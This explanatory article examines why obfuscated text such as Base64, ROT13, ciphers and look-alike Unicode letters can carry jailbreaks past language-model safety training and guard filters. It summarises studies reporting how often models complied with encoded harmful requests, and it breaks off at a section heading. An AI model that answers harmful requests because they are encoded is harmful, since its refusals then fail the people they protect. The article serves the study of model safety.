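# Why obfuscated text reaches a model's understanding but slips past its safety training

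## Characters, encodings and refusal training

Obfuscated text is text written in an altered form that still lets a reader recover its meaning. The alteration can be an encoding, a cipher, a respelling, or a swap of letters for look-alikes from another alphabet. Large language models can read much of this text. Developers train the models to refuse harmful requests, but they may refuse less reliably when a request is obfuscated.

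To show what such changes do, the table gives one harmless question in plain English, then in Base64 (a standard way of writing computer data with letters, digits and a few symbols), and then with a Cyrillic letter in place of the first "a" in "capital".

| Version | Text | Characters | Bytes in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | What is the capital of France? | 30 | 30 |
| Base64 | V2hhdCBpcyB0aGUgY2FwaXRhbCBvZiBGcmFuY2U/ | 40 | 40 |
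| Look-alike | What is the cаpital of France? | 30 | 31 |

Someone who reads English will answer the first and third versions without noticing that they differ, but will need a decoder to read the second.

Software that compares strings (sequences of characters) checks the numbers behind the letters one by one. It reports that the third version is a different string from the plain one because one of the thirty numbers does not match. A filter searching for the word "capital" would find it only in the plain version.

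A capable language model can usually work out all three and answer "Paris". *Base64Bench*, a test on the forum LessWrong of how well models encode and decode Base64, describes the results as "pretty impressive". *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models generally recognize a look-alike character and read it as the original, but miss some, including a variant of the digit 7 that people read without trouble. A model that takes in text never receives the shapes of the letters, so a look-alike doesn't fool it in the way it fools a person. To read the look-alike as the original, the model has to have learned that one often stands in for the other.

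### Characters, code points and glyphs

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard that nearly all of them now use, assigns each character a number called its code point. People write code points in base 16 after the prefix "U+", so the Latin small a is U+0061 and the Cyrillic letter that looks like it is U+0430. Version 18.0, which the Unicode Consortium announced in September 2026, brought the total to 172,808 characters.

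A character in this sense is abstract, "the letter a", with no fixed shape. The font supplies the shape on the screen, which is called a glyph. The same code point therefore has different glyphs in Times and Helvetica, and a font can draw two code points identically. Code points and glyphs also don't always correspond one to one. W3C's *Character encodings* gives the example of the Vietnamese letter ề, which a reader sees as one letter but a computer may store as three code points: a plain e, a circumflex and a grave accent.

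Unicode also sorts characters by script, a set of letters and signs shared by one or more writing systems. For example, the Unicode Consortium's *Glossary of Unicode Terms* notes that Russian and Ukrainian each use a different part of the Cyrillic script. Latin, Greek and Cyrillic count as separate scripts, although they have a common ancestor and several identical-looking letters. Whistler (2023) gives several reasons for this decision in a technical note. Readers of one alphabet regard the others as foreign. Older computer standards already kept them separate, so software using a merged set could not have exchanged text with existing files. Merging would also have broken the conversion between capital and small letters. The small form of B is b in Latin, β in Greek and в in Cyrillic, so software with a single shared B would have to guess from the surrounding text which was meant.

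Look-alike characters are thus a lasting by-product of a sensible design. The standard term for them is confusables, and a single one is also called a homoglyph. The problem appeared early in web browsers, in domain names.

Unicode normalization removes some differences between strings that look the same. The letter ç can be one code point or a c followed by a separate cedilla, and normalization can convert either spelling into the other so that they match. It does not help with the Cyrillic а, which is a different character from the Latin one. W3C's *Character Model for the World Wide Web* (2026), a working draft on string matching, warns that two identical-looking strings may still fail to match even after the most aggressive form of normalization. Invisible characters cause similar mismatches. Some have ordinary uses, such as controlling how Persian letters join. But the Unicode Consortium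 now recommends that software make irregular uses of one family of them visible, because researchers have shown that long runs of these characters can be used to attack AI applications.

Even a word count can differ between people and software. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) gives the example of a short sentence containing emojis and homoglyphs. A person would count eight words in it, but one widely used text-analysis program counted nine, and two others counted thirteen.

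### Encodings and ciphers

The word "encoding" has two meanings here. One is a character encoding, which turns code points into bytes, the eight-bit units that computers store and send. The most common character encoding, UTF-8, uses one byte for each basic Latin letter and two for each Cyrillic letter, so the look-alike question in the table has 30 characters but takes up 31 bytes.

Base64 is an encoding in another sense. It rewrites existing bytes using a small set of basic characters, so that they can pass through systems, such as older email software, that accept only such characters. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006), the internet standard for Base64, sets out the procedure. The encoder takes three bytes (24 bits) at a time and splits them into four groups of six bits. Each group is a number from 0 to 63, which corresponds to one character in the sequence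 A to Z, a to z, 0 to 9, + and /.

The first three letters of the example, "Wha", go through it like this:

- The bytes are 87, 104 and 97, or 01010111 01101000 01100001 in bits.
- Regrouped in sixes, the same bits read 010101 110110 100001 100001.
- Those are the numbers 21, 54, 33 and 33, which stand for V, 2, h and h.

The whole question is 30 bytes long, which divides evenly by three and encodes to 40 characters. When the division leaves a remainder, the encoder fills the last group with equals signs. The look-alike version, at 31 bytes, would become 44 characters and end in two equals signs. Its extra byte shifts every later byte by one place, so the Base64 text would also be quite different from that point on. A letter's encoding therefore depends on its position and its neighbours. *Base64Bench* gives this as one reason why perfect encoding and decoding is hard for a language model.

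Base64 needs no key, so anyone who knows the alphabet can decode it. Josefsson states in the standard that the method "does not provide any computational confidentiality", and notes that users have revealed passwords by copying network logs into reports, not realizing that the passwords were only encoded.

Ciphers are meant to conceal. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a cipher in its glossary as a series of transformations that converts plaintext to ciphertext with a key. In the Caesar cipher, one of the oldest, the key is the number of places by which to shift every letter. ROT13 is the Caesar cipher with a shift of thirteen. It turns the example into "Jung vf gur pncvgny bs Senapr?" and "Paris" into "Cnevf". Since the alphabet has 26 letters, a second shift of thirteen restores the original. Everyone who uses ROT13 knows the key, so in practice it conceals about as little as Base64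 does. A model can't read a message protected by modern encryption without the secret key, so its response to such a message needs no special explanation.

Models vary greatly in how well they read encoded text, so a claim such as "models can read Base64" should name the model. In April 2026, the programming author Al Sweigart gave several chatbots a harmless message in ROT13, and even the fast models, which answer without long reasoning, understood it (*Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, 2026). In the same month, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reported that none of the models it tested could decode ROT13, and that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, could not decode Base64 either. Writing in a cipher may be harder than reading one. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*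 (2025) describes failed attempts to get four open models, including the large Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, to reason in legible ROT13, though Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku did so when asked.

### Tokens

A language model receives text as tokens, usually words or parts of words, rather than as characters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. Developers build that list from a large sample of text before they train the model, and frequent character sequences get their own entries. A common word like "capital" is typically a single token, but if a Cyrillic letter replaces one of its letters, the tokenizer splits the word into several less common pieces. It also splits Base64 strings, at points that may not match their four-character groups or the boundaries of the encoded words.

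*CyrillicQA* (2026) tested a model on questions written in ordinary spelling, in Cyrillic letters sound by sound, and in the phonetic alphabet that linguists use. The Cyrillic version needed nearly twice as many tokens per character as ordinary spelling, and the odds of a correct answer were about fifteen times higher with ordinary spelling. But the phonetic alphabet needed almost three and a half times as many tokens as ordinary spelling, and the model did not do significantly worse on it. The model's familiarity with a way of writing may therefore matter more than the number of tokens.

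Look-alike characters can fool software that classifies text. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a detector of machine-written text. The detector caught every machine-written sample in its original form, but it missed 13% of them when about 15 characters per text were replaced with look-alikes, and 41% when about 60 were. Further swaps made hardly any difference. The paper attributes the misses to the swaps turning common tokens into rare ones, which the detector had learned little about. The detector was not a safety filter, so the percentages do not carry over to one, but many safety filters also work on tokens.

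### From predicting text to refusing requests

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. It picks up whatever helps with prediction, including French and Base64, without anyone having to teach them as subjects. The blog post *LLMs Understand Base64* offers the plausible guess that models learned to decode Base64 because so many web pages contain it.

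A pretrained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers then train it to follow instructions, using examples of requests with good answers and, usually, ratings that compare answers. This behavior generalizes beyond the examples. A model will answer a question in German without being told to translate it first, and *LLMs Understand Base64* proposes that the model similarly treats a decoded Base64 message as an instruction to carry out, not just as data to convert.

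Safety training uses much the same methods to teach the model which requests to refuse, among other things. A refusal is a reply that declines to help, sometimes with a reason or a safer alternative. Developers also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process, so that the model learns to answer them. The model develops a learned tendency to refuse certain requests, rather than checking each one against a list of banned requests.

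Many companies add guards, which are separate filters or classifiers that check what goes into a model or what comes out. A guard can be a simple word list or a language model, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3 or the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. A guard may be worse at reading encoded text than the model behind it, but this is hard to measure. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) asked the base models of both guards to write out encoded text, and neither recovered any Base64 text, but it cautions that under most conditions its test could not determine what the models were able to decode. Guards can also flag harmless text. When Sweigart sent the ROT13 message to Claude Opus 4.6, a safety filter paused the chat, although the message only asked the model to call the sender Christopher if it understood the text.

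A word list misses a harmful request in Base64 because it cannot decode the text. A model's failure to refuse the same request is harder to explain, because the model can often understand Base64. If it answers "Paris" to an encoded question about the capital of France, it must in some form have worked out what the question was. Unless a developer adds a separate step, no component decodes the message and passes the plain text to a safety check. The same network interprets the text and determines the response in the same pass over the same tokens. A model may therefore understand an encoded request well enough to carry it out and still not refuse it, even though it would refuse the same request in plain English. This failure is usually called mismatched generalization, meaning that safety training does not carry over to every form of writing that the model learned to read in pretraining.

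## Mismatched generalization

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) introduced the term "mismatched generalization" in *Jailbroken*, a study of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. They say it occurs when "safety training fails to generalize to a domain for which capabilities exist". They attribute it to inputs that are unlike anything in the safety-training data but within the much broader range of text the model learned from in pretraining.

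A model may refuse harmful requests in a form of writing that its safety training never included. The input then fits the description of mismatched generalization but not the definition, because the safety training has not failed. Establishing mismatched generalization for Base64 therefore requires showing both that developers left Base64 out of safety training and that the model refuses harmful requests less often when they are in Base64.

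### The gap between two sets

Mismatched generalization happens on inputs that a model can decode and follow but on which its safety training has no effect. The model therefore fails to refuse harmful requests in these inputs.

If a model answers "Paris" to the Base64 question about the capital of France, then this input is in D, but we learn nothing about S because the model should answer that question in any form.

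Both sets vary from model to model. If a new model reads more ciphers than the last one but its safety training stays the same, D grows and S may not, so the gap can widen. The boundaries of the sets are also blurred in practice. A model may refuse one Base64 request and answer the next, so researchers report rates instead of sorting whole encodings into one set or the other.

In *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) similarly treat the text from each stage of training as a region, and locate mismatched generalization in the parts of the pretraining region that safety training never reached. They add a weakness that the two sets leave out. Even the region that safety training covers may have too few examples in some places, where small changes to a prompt can get a harmful request through. This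 could matter for look-alike characters. A sentence with one Cyrillic letter is much closer to ordinary English than a Base64 string is, so a failure on that sentence might come from a shortage of examples within S rather than from a form of writing outside it.

### Competing objectives and incomprehension

Besides mismatched generalization, Wei and colleagues identify a second cause of jailbreaks, competing objectives, in which a prompt brings the aims of different training stages into conflict. For example, the prompt may tell the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. The model has learned to follow harmless instructions like that one, and in ordinary text an enthusiastic opening rarely leads into a refusal. When Wei and colleagues replaced the enthusiastic phrase with "Hello!", GPT-4 complied with 2 of 32 harmful requests instead of 7.

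In that case the request is in plain English, and the model would refuse it if the user simply asked. Safety training pushes the model toward refusal, but something else outweighs it. In mismatched generalization, nothing needs to outweigh safety training, because it has little effect on how the model responds to the input.

Mismatched generalization and competing objectives call for different remedies. Adding encoded requests to the safety-training data might shrink the range of inputs that a model understands but its safety training doesn't cover. Wei and colleagues doubt that more data would fix competing objectives, which they trace to the goal of the training itself. The training method behind GPT-4's predecessors rewards good answers but also penalizes the model for drifting too far from its pretrained behavior, so it trades safety against text prediction.

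A model that cannot decode an obfuscated request will not give harmful help with it, so a simple count of harmful answers will make the model look safe, as if its safety training had generalized to that form of text. To tell incomprehension from refusal, an experimenter has to ask a harmless question in the same form and see whether the model can answer.

### The argument and its weak points

The explanation rests on three premises:

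1. Pretraining covers more forms of writing than safety training does.
2. The model can follow instructions in those additional forms.
3. Its tendency to refuse does not carry over to them.

The evidence that safety training doesn't cover obfuscated text is mostly circumstantial. Wei and colleagues think it likely that safety training contained nothing as unnatural as instructions in Base64. But OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data private, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they offer only "indirect confirmation" of their hypotheses. Developers can also add a form of writing to the safety data once they learn that it causes trouble, and the claim would then be false for that form.

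Safety training can't cover every obfuscated form by adding them one at a time, because people can keep inventing ciphers and respellings. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and it resisted nearly all the role-play prompts in the study, several of which worked well on GPT-4. But it complied with 12 of 32 harmful requests when both the request and the answer were in Base64.

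Whether a model can follow instructions in these forms depends on the model and the form. When GPT-4 received only a Base64 string, with no instruction to decode or answer it, it correctly answered the harmless test question in the string, so it had treated the decoded text as a request. It was much worse at ROT13. Wei and colleagues labelled 20 of its 32 replies to ROT13 requests as unclear, meaning that they neither refused nor gave a harmful answer on the topic. In one such reply, the model misread a word and recommended some websites for fonts. When a model fails because it misunderstood the request, the failure is not evidence for or against the explanation.

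Most of the dispute concerns refusal. Safety training carries over to some kinds of text it did not cover. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) trained models on safety examples in 43 languages and reports that the benefit extended to 16 others. However, *Multilingual Refusal Alignment* (2026) found that training in English alone was not enough to make models safe in other languages, even for the same kinds of harm. If refusal can spread from one language to another, it might also spread to an encoding, but an encoding is less like ordinary text than another human language is, and the difference may be too great.

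Another objection comes from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained o1 to recall the text of its safety policies and reason about them. In the published example, o1 receives a harmful request in ROT13, decodes it in its reasoning, recognizes that the policy forbids helping, and refuses. This suggests a way to close the gap between what a model understands and what its safety training covers, because once the model has written the request in plain English, it is working with the kind of text that the training covered. OpenAI also reports that the method generalizes strongly to safety cases unlike those in training. Still, the ROT13 case is a single example that OpenAI chose, and its instructions closely match the ones that Wei and colleagues had published for their own ROT13 test a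 year and a half earlier.

Reasoning alone does not make a model safer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3, an open model with a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off. Switching it on, with the weights unchanged, raised the share of unsafe final answers at every size, for example from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter version. If o1 refuses encoded requests reliably, it is probably because of what OpenAI trained it to reason about, and not just because of the extra steps.

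### The 2023 experiment

Wei and colleagues ran their main test in April and May 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests, taking 16 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and adapting 16 from a set that Anthropic had collected while looking for weaknesses in its models. The developers themselves considered these requests harmful and had probably drawn on them in safety training.

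The researchers sent each request in plain English and then with 29 jailbreak methods, several of which used Base64. They read and labelled the replies by hand because many were encoded or contained errors. They counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined to engage with the harmful part of the request, and as harmful compliance if the reply was harmful and on topic. They labelled all other replies "unclear". They did not consider whether a harmful answer was accurate or useful.

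The table converts the published fractions for the Base64 tests into numbers of requests. Each cell gives harmful compliance, refusals and unclear replies, in that order.

| In Base64 | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 / 30 / 1 | 0 / 32 / 0 | 1 / 31 / 0 |
| Answer only | 2 / 30 / 0 | 1 / 30 / 1 | 0 / 3 / 29 |
| Request only | 3 / 28 / 1 | 0 / 31 / 1 | 0 / 17 / 15 |
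| Request only, with no instructions | 5 / 26 / 1 | 1 / 30 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 32 |
| Request and answer | 11 / 21 / 0 | 12 / 18 / 2 | 1 / 2 / 29 |

Encoding only the request is the most direct test of the explanation, because the only other change is a short instruction to respond to encoded text. On GPT-4, it raised the number of harmful requests the model complied with from 1 to 3, or from 3% to 9%. This is weak evidence, because if encoding made no difference, a gap of two or more would still appear by chance about 60% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. When the researchers reran the Base64 tests on the OpenAI models to correct a typing error, some counts changed by one. Claude v1.3 complied with none of the requests in this test.

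GPT-4 refused 28 of the 32 encoded requests, so refusal had evidently carried over to Base64 in most cases. In an example from the paper's appendix, GPT-4 wrote out the decoded request in English and then declined to help, much as o1 did later.

Encoding the answer as well had a much larger effect. GPT-4 complied with 11 requests (0.34) and Claude v1.3 with 12. A difference as large as GPT-4's, 11 against 1, would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. But this result mixes the effects of mismatched generalization and competing objectives. Wei and colleagues point out that a model's decision to refuse depends partly on the words it has already produced, and that an encoded answer exploits this in the same way as an enthusiastic opening, their example of competing objectives.

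Asking for an encoded answer to a plain request hardly worked, producing 2 harmful replies from GPT-4 and 1 from Claude, so the encoded request must contribute something to the combined effect, though how much is unclear. Wei and colleagues conclude that encoding the request matters more than encoding the answer, but the separate tests differ by only one request on GPT-4, and by one in the opposite direction on Claude. Another possibility is that the models were never trained to write refusals in Base64. That would also be mismatched generalization, but in the model's output rather than its input.

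GPT-3.5 Turbo, by contrast, could not read Base64 well enough to be vulnerable to it. When both the request and the answer were encoded, it gave 29 unclear replies and complied with one request, the same number as in plain English. It also failed the harmless control question about a mythical creature (the answer was "unicorn") in all four Base64 tests. Stronger safety training does not explain its low compliance, since one role-play prompt got it to give harmful answers to 31 of the 32 requests.

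GPT-4's ability to follow Base64 supports the claim that the weakness appears as models become more capable, since it matters whether safety training extends to Base64 only once a model can follow it. Wei and colleagues expected the problem to grow with scale and argued that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they call safety-capability parity. However, the evidence comes from comparing only two models, and OpenAI had changed the safety training between them as well as the capabilities.

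The GPT-3.5 results also show that a refusal is weak evidence that a model has understood. When only the request was in Base64, GPT-3.5 refused 17 times, even though it could not answer the harmless control question in the same form. The control was limited to one question per test. Claude v1.3 failed it when both request and answer were encoded, but gave 12 on-topic harmful answers in the same test, so it could read Base64 at least some of the time.

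### A model with a known gap

Nobody outside the companies could check what GPT-4's safety training contained. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial data, so they knew exactly what each stage of training covered.

Each input in their data combines task markers, which stand for operations such as "design", with a string of symbols that stands for the thing to operate on, such as "bicycle". An operation is usually neither safe nor unsafe by itself. A request to design a bicycle is harmless, as is a request for the history of bombs, but a request to design a bomb is harmful. The researchers therefore labeled certain combinations of operation and symbols "unsafe".

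In the artificial language, each task marker stands for a fixed rule that replaces every symbol with another. The model first learned the grammar of the symbol strings and the rules for the markers, then learned to apply the rules on request. Finally, in safety fine-tuning, it learned to output a special "null" symbol for unsafe combinations and to carry out the safe ones as before.

To create mismatched generalization, the researchers left some task markers out of safety fine-tuning. Each omitted marker stood for exactly the same rule as one they included. This is like a request that safety training covers in English but not in another language. The model can interpret the omitted marker, and it has learned to refuse the same operation under a different marker. Both conditions are true by design, so the experiment tests only whether refusal carries over to the omitted marker.

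Often it did not, and the researchers looked inside the model to see why. They recorded its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and averaged them separately over safe and unsafe inputs. For any new input x with activations a(x), they then calculated

τ(x) = ‖a(x) − μ_U‖ − ‖a(x) − μ_S‖

where μ_U is the average for unsafe inputs, μ_S is the average for safe ones, and the double bars denote distance. The value is positive when an input lies closer to the safe average and negative when it lies closer to the unsafe one. After safety fine-tuning, ordinary safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers. Stronger fine-tuning methods pushed the clusters further apart.

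Safety fine-tuning produced this separation with a small change to the model's weights. The change greatly affected the activations of unsafe inputs but hardly altered those of safe inputs. Successful jailbreaks, including those with the omitted markers, had activations much like those of safe inputs. The change barely affected them, and the model processed them as if they were safe. The researchers also made the weight change larger than fine-tuning had made it. With the weakest of the fine-tuning methods, this made the model more resistant to jailbreaks without harming its performance on safe inputs, which is good evidence that the change causes the refusals.

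The study shows that a model can fail in the proposed way. It can learn that two markers mean the same thing, learn to refuse requests with one, and still carry out requests with the other. The study supports only limited conclusions about Base64, for two reasons. The researchers examined activations only from successful attacks, so the finding shows what a failure looks like but not how common failures are. The artificial setting may also make refusal unusually hard to generalize. Safety training can normally build on what a language model learned about weapons, fraud and other harms in pretraining, but in the artificial data "unsafe" is a made-up label that the model first encounters in safety fine-tuning.

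Jain and colleagues also found separate clusters in Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions in ordinary language. The clusters, at least, are therefore not a quirk of the artificial data.

### A test on later models

In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) tested the explanation on five models from the generation after GPT-4. They encrypted harmless texts, harmful requests and harmful answers with nine methods, and asked the models only to decrypt them. Each prompt included a worked example of the cipher.

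Models varied widely in their ability to decode text. On harmless text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at least 0.96 out of 1 on the Caesar cipher, Morse code and Atbash, a cipher that swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. GPT-4o did well on Caesar and Morse but scored only 0.39 on Atbash. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large could barely read any of the three, and no model could read the harder ciphers. The researchers conclude that models can decode only the methods that appear in their pretraining data.

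The next table gives the percentage of texts that the two strongest models decrypted without a single error.

| Model | Cipher | Harmless texts | Harmful requests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Caesar | 99 | 64 | 78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Morse | 95 | 61 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Atbash | 90 | 58 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | Caesar | 90 | 76 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | Morse | 86 | 86 | 89 |
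| GPT-4o | Atbash | 17 | 4 | 3 |

Maskey and colleagues argue that every model that could decrypt the text failed in one of two ways. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often failed to decrypt harmful requests. They count this as excessive refusal because decrypting a sentence is not the same as acting on it. GPT-4o wrote out harmful answers about as readily as harmless text, which they count as unsafe output.

Claude's behavior on the Caesar cipher is evidence that safety training reaches encoded text. On harmful requests, a score that gives credit for partly correct text fell from 1.00 to 0.65, just as far as the percentage of perfect answers. One would expect this if Claude decrypted about two-thirds of the requests perfectly and declined the rest. On Atbash, the partial-credit score fell only from 0.98 to 0.89, so most of the imperfect answers were probably small decoding errors and not refusals.

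GPT-4o's results are consistent with a gap between D and S, but they do not establish one. A user who submits an encrypted text for decoding already has its content, so a model might reasonably treat the job as conversion. Mismatched generalization requires that GPT-4o be more reluctant to repeat a harmful text in plain English than to decode the same text from a cipher. The study leaves this open because it compares harmful with harmless text in the same cipher.

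Measuring refusal requires harmless encoded requests as well as harmful ones. The models in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) gave nearly the same results on harmful encoded prompts, so those prompts alone could not distinguish a model that recognizes harm from one that refuses anything encoded. The harm gap, which is the difference between a model's refusal rates on harmful and matching harmless requests, can distinguish them.

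## How a model reads disguised text

Comparing a model's refusals of harmful and harmless encoded requests is informative only if the model can read both. To read obfuscated text, a model has to recover the plain version's meaning well enough to use it in its answer. It may do this without writing out the plain version, and it may recover only part of the meaning.

### One word in four forms

The table shows the word "capital" from the earlier example in four forms, each with one possible split into tokens. The exact split varies between tokenizers.

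| Form | Text | Bytes | Possible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | capital | 7 | capital |
| Look-alike | cаpital | 8 | c · а · pital |
| Spaced | c a p i t a l | 13 | c · a · p · i · t · a · l |
| Base64 | Y2FwaXRhbA== | 12 | Y · 2 · F · wa · XR · hb · A · == |

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes byte-pair encoding, the method most tokenizers use to build their list of tokens. A program splits a large sample of text into single bytes, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often, and adds that pair to the list as a new token. It repeats this many times, so common words become single tokens. To tokenize new text, the program splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order.

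The Cyrillic letter interrupts the merging. Text rarely contains a Latin c followed by a Cyrillic а, so the tokenizer probably has no token that spans the two and uses shorter ones instead. The Cyrillic а is common in Russian, so its two bytes probably have a token of their own. A rarer look-alike may not have one, in which case the model receives its bytes separately.

Models can learn to piece together the bytes that make up a character. In 2023, Anthropic's interpretability researchers described the features of a tiny one-layer model in the Transformer Circuits Thread. A feature is a pattern in a model's activations that responds to a particular kind of input. One feature responded to the byte that begins most Hebrew letters and predicted the bytes that could complete a letter.

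Inserted spaces leave the letters in place, but byte-pair encoding doesn't merge across a space, so the word stays in seven pieces. In the Base64 row, the tokens "wa" and "hb" each span two of the encoding's four-character groups. A word's Base64 form also depends on its position in the text. With one space in front, "capital" becomes IGNhcGl0YWw=, which has no group in common with the form in the table. A model that had only memorized words in Base64 would need to memorize several forms of each one.

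### Putting the pieces back together

When a word arrives in pieces, the model has to combine them before it can use the word's meaning. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced this process in Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers. They took words that the model normally receives as one token, split each into two, and compared the activations at the last piece, near the end of the network, with those for the intact word. A similarity of 1 would mean the model had fully rebuilt the word. "Folder", split into "fo" and "lder", scored 0.94, but "food", split into "fo" and "od", scored 0.51.

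The model does much of the joining of a word's pieces in its second layer. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, carries a weak signal from the first piece to the last. The feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, then combines that signal with the last piece. Copying the attention output from a successful run into a failed one closed 53% of the gap between the two runs. Joining words split into six pieces took about the first fifth of the network. All twelve models in the study used the same two steps, though some spread them over more layers.

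Where a word is split can determine whether the model recovers it. Llama predicted nearly the same next words after "ad" and "vanced" as after an intact "advanced". But when the split was "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

The words in this experiment were spelled normally, so it shows that models can piece together a badly split word, but not that they can recognize one containing a foreign letter. Reassembly also fails fairly often. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that 23% of multi-token words never became identifiable from the activations at their last token.

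Models cope well even when every word in a passage is split in an unusual way. Zheng and colleagues split ordinary English into single characters and tested three models on 20 benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B kept 90.8% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B kept 62.0%. The models with higher normal scores kept more of their performance. The Llama model could correctly repeat an unusually split word 92% of the time, but it did little better than chance at telling such a word from a real misspelling. It therefore seems to have read the text as badly spelled English.

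This tolerance is weaker in other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested 27 languages in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* and found that cutting text into tokens at random lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by an average of 23.7%, Qwen3-8B's by 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B's by 9.9%. Scores fell more in languages whose words already take many tokens.

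In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) scrambled long words by shuffling their inner letters, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", and measured how similar Llama models' activations were to those for the original word. With a quarter of the inner letters shuffled, the similarity was nearly perfect by the last layer. With all of them shuffled, it reached only about 0.5. Removing the rest of the sentence made almost no difference, which suggests that the models worked mainly from the letters. However, they took the measurement at the scrambled word, where a Llama model can't yet use the words that follow. Those later words could still help it make sense of the sentence.

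*Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reached a similar result with BERT, an older type of language model. Versions trained on text with shuffled inner letters performed almost as well as normal ones, but shuffling whole words lost information.

### Rules learned in pretraining

Base64 and ciphers replace the spelling altogether, so the model needs to know the decoding rule. It can learn the rule in pretraining or infer it from examples in the prompt, and it can apply the rule step by step in writing.

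Base64 is the clearest case of a rule learned in pretraining. The one-layer model from 2023 already had three features for it: one responded to Base64 in general, one to single digits within it, and one to Base64 that decodes to readable text, usually computer code. When the researchers forced a feature to stay active, the model wrote text of the matching kind. A one-layer model is far too simple to decode a message, but this one had learned to distinguish Base64 from other text and to distinguish between kinds of Base64.

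Larger models can decode Base64. *Base64Bench*, from October 2025, tested models without tools or written reasoning, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, encoded or decoded 75.9% of strings perfectly. Small models managed common words but failed on random characters, as one would expect if they had memorized familiar strings. Claude perfectly decoded 58% of random strings of about 130 characters, which it cannot have seen before. It may be doing the arithmetic on bits, or it may have learned a very large table of four-character groups.

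By October 2026, even the companies' smaller models could decode nearly all short Base64 messages. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a study of hidden messages, included a check in which three models received texts containing plainly visible encoded strings.

| Model | Base64, out of 87 | Hexadecimal, out of 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 87 | 55 |
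| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87 | 55 |

Hexadecimal writes each byte as two characters from 0–9 and A–F. The scoring ignored capitalization and all characters except letters, so it did not require perfect copies. GPT-3.5 failed to answer one harmless Base64 question in 2023, and some small open models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, still failed at Base64 in 2026.

Models also learn look-alike letters in pretraining, but less completely. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (Ochilov, Narzullayev and Zaripov, 2026) tested models on scanned documents in which Latin and Cyrillic letters had been confused. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, restored 52.4% of the 359 look-alike errors. ByT5, which reads raw bytes instead of tokens, restored 91.3%. The researchers had trained ByT5 on artificial errors of this kind, so its lead does not come from reading bytes alone.

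### Rules inferred from examples

A user can also invent a substitution and show the model examples of it. Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can pick up such a rule in *ICL CIPHERS*. They consistently replaced some of the tokens in a task, for instance writing "apple" wherever the text had "school". For comparison, they replaced the same tokens with a different random token each time, which leaves no rule to find. If models do better with the consistent version, they must be using the rule in some way.

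With 20 solved examples in the prompt, consistent substitution gave higher accuracy than random substitution in 13 of 16 combinations of model and task, by up to 9.5 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B, judging whether product reviews were positive, scored 72.3% with consistent substitution and 64.7% with random substitution. With 50 examples, the difference grew to about 10 points. The difference was close to zero on a task about what pronouns refer to. A 70-billion-parameter Llama did better overall but gained no more from consistency than the 8B model.

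This is good evidence that models learn something from the examples, but weaker evidence that they decode the text. If "today" replaces "love", for example, a model could learn that reviews containing "today" tend to be positive without connecting the word to "love".

Fang and colleagues also looked inside Llama and found that, after enough examples, it ranked the substitute above the original as a likely next word. They take this as a sign that the model was working out the cipher, but repetition could also explain it. Models tend to repeat words that occur often in a prompt, and only the consistent version repeats its substitutes. The study tested models from 2024, none of which reasoned before answering, so newer ones may well do better.

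One example is probably not enough for a difficult cipher, judging by the failures on harder ciphers in the tests by Maskey and colleagues.

### Decoding in writing

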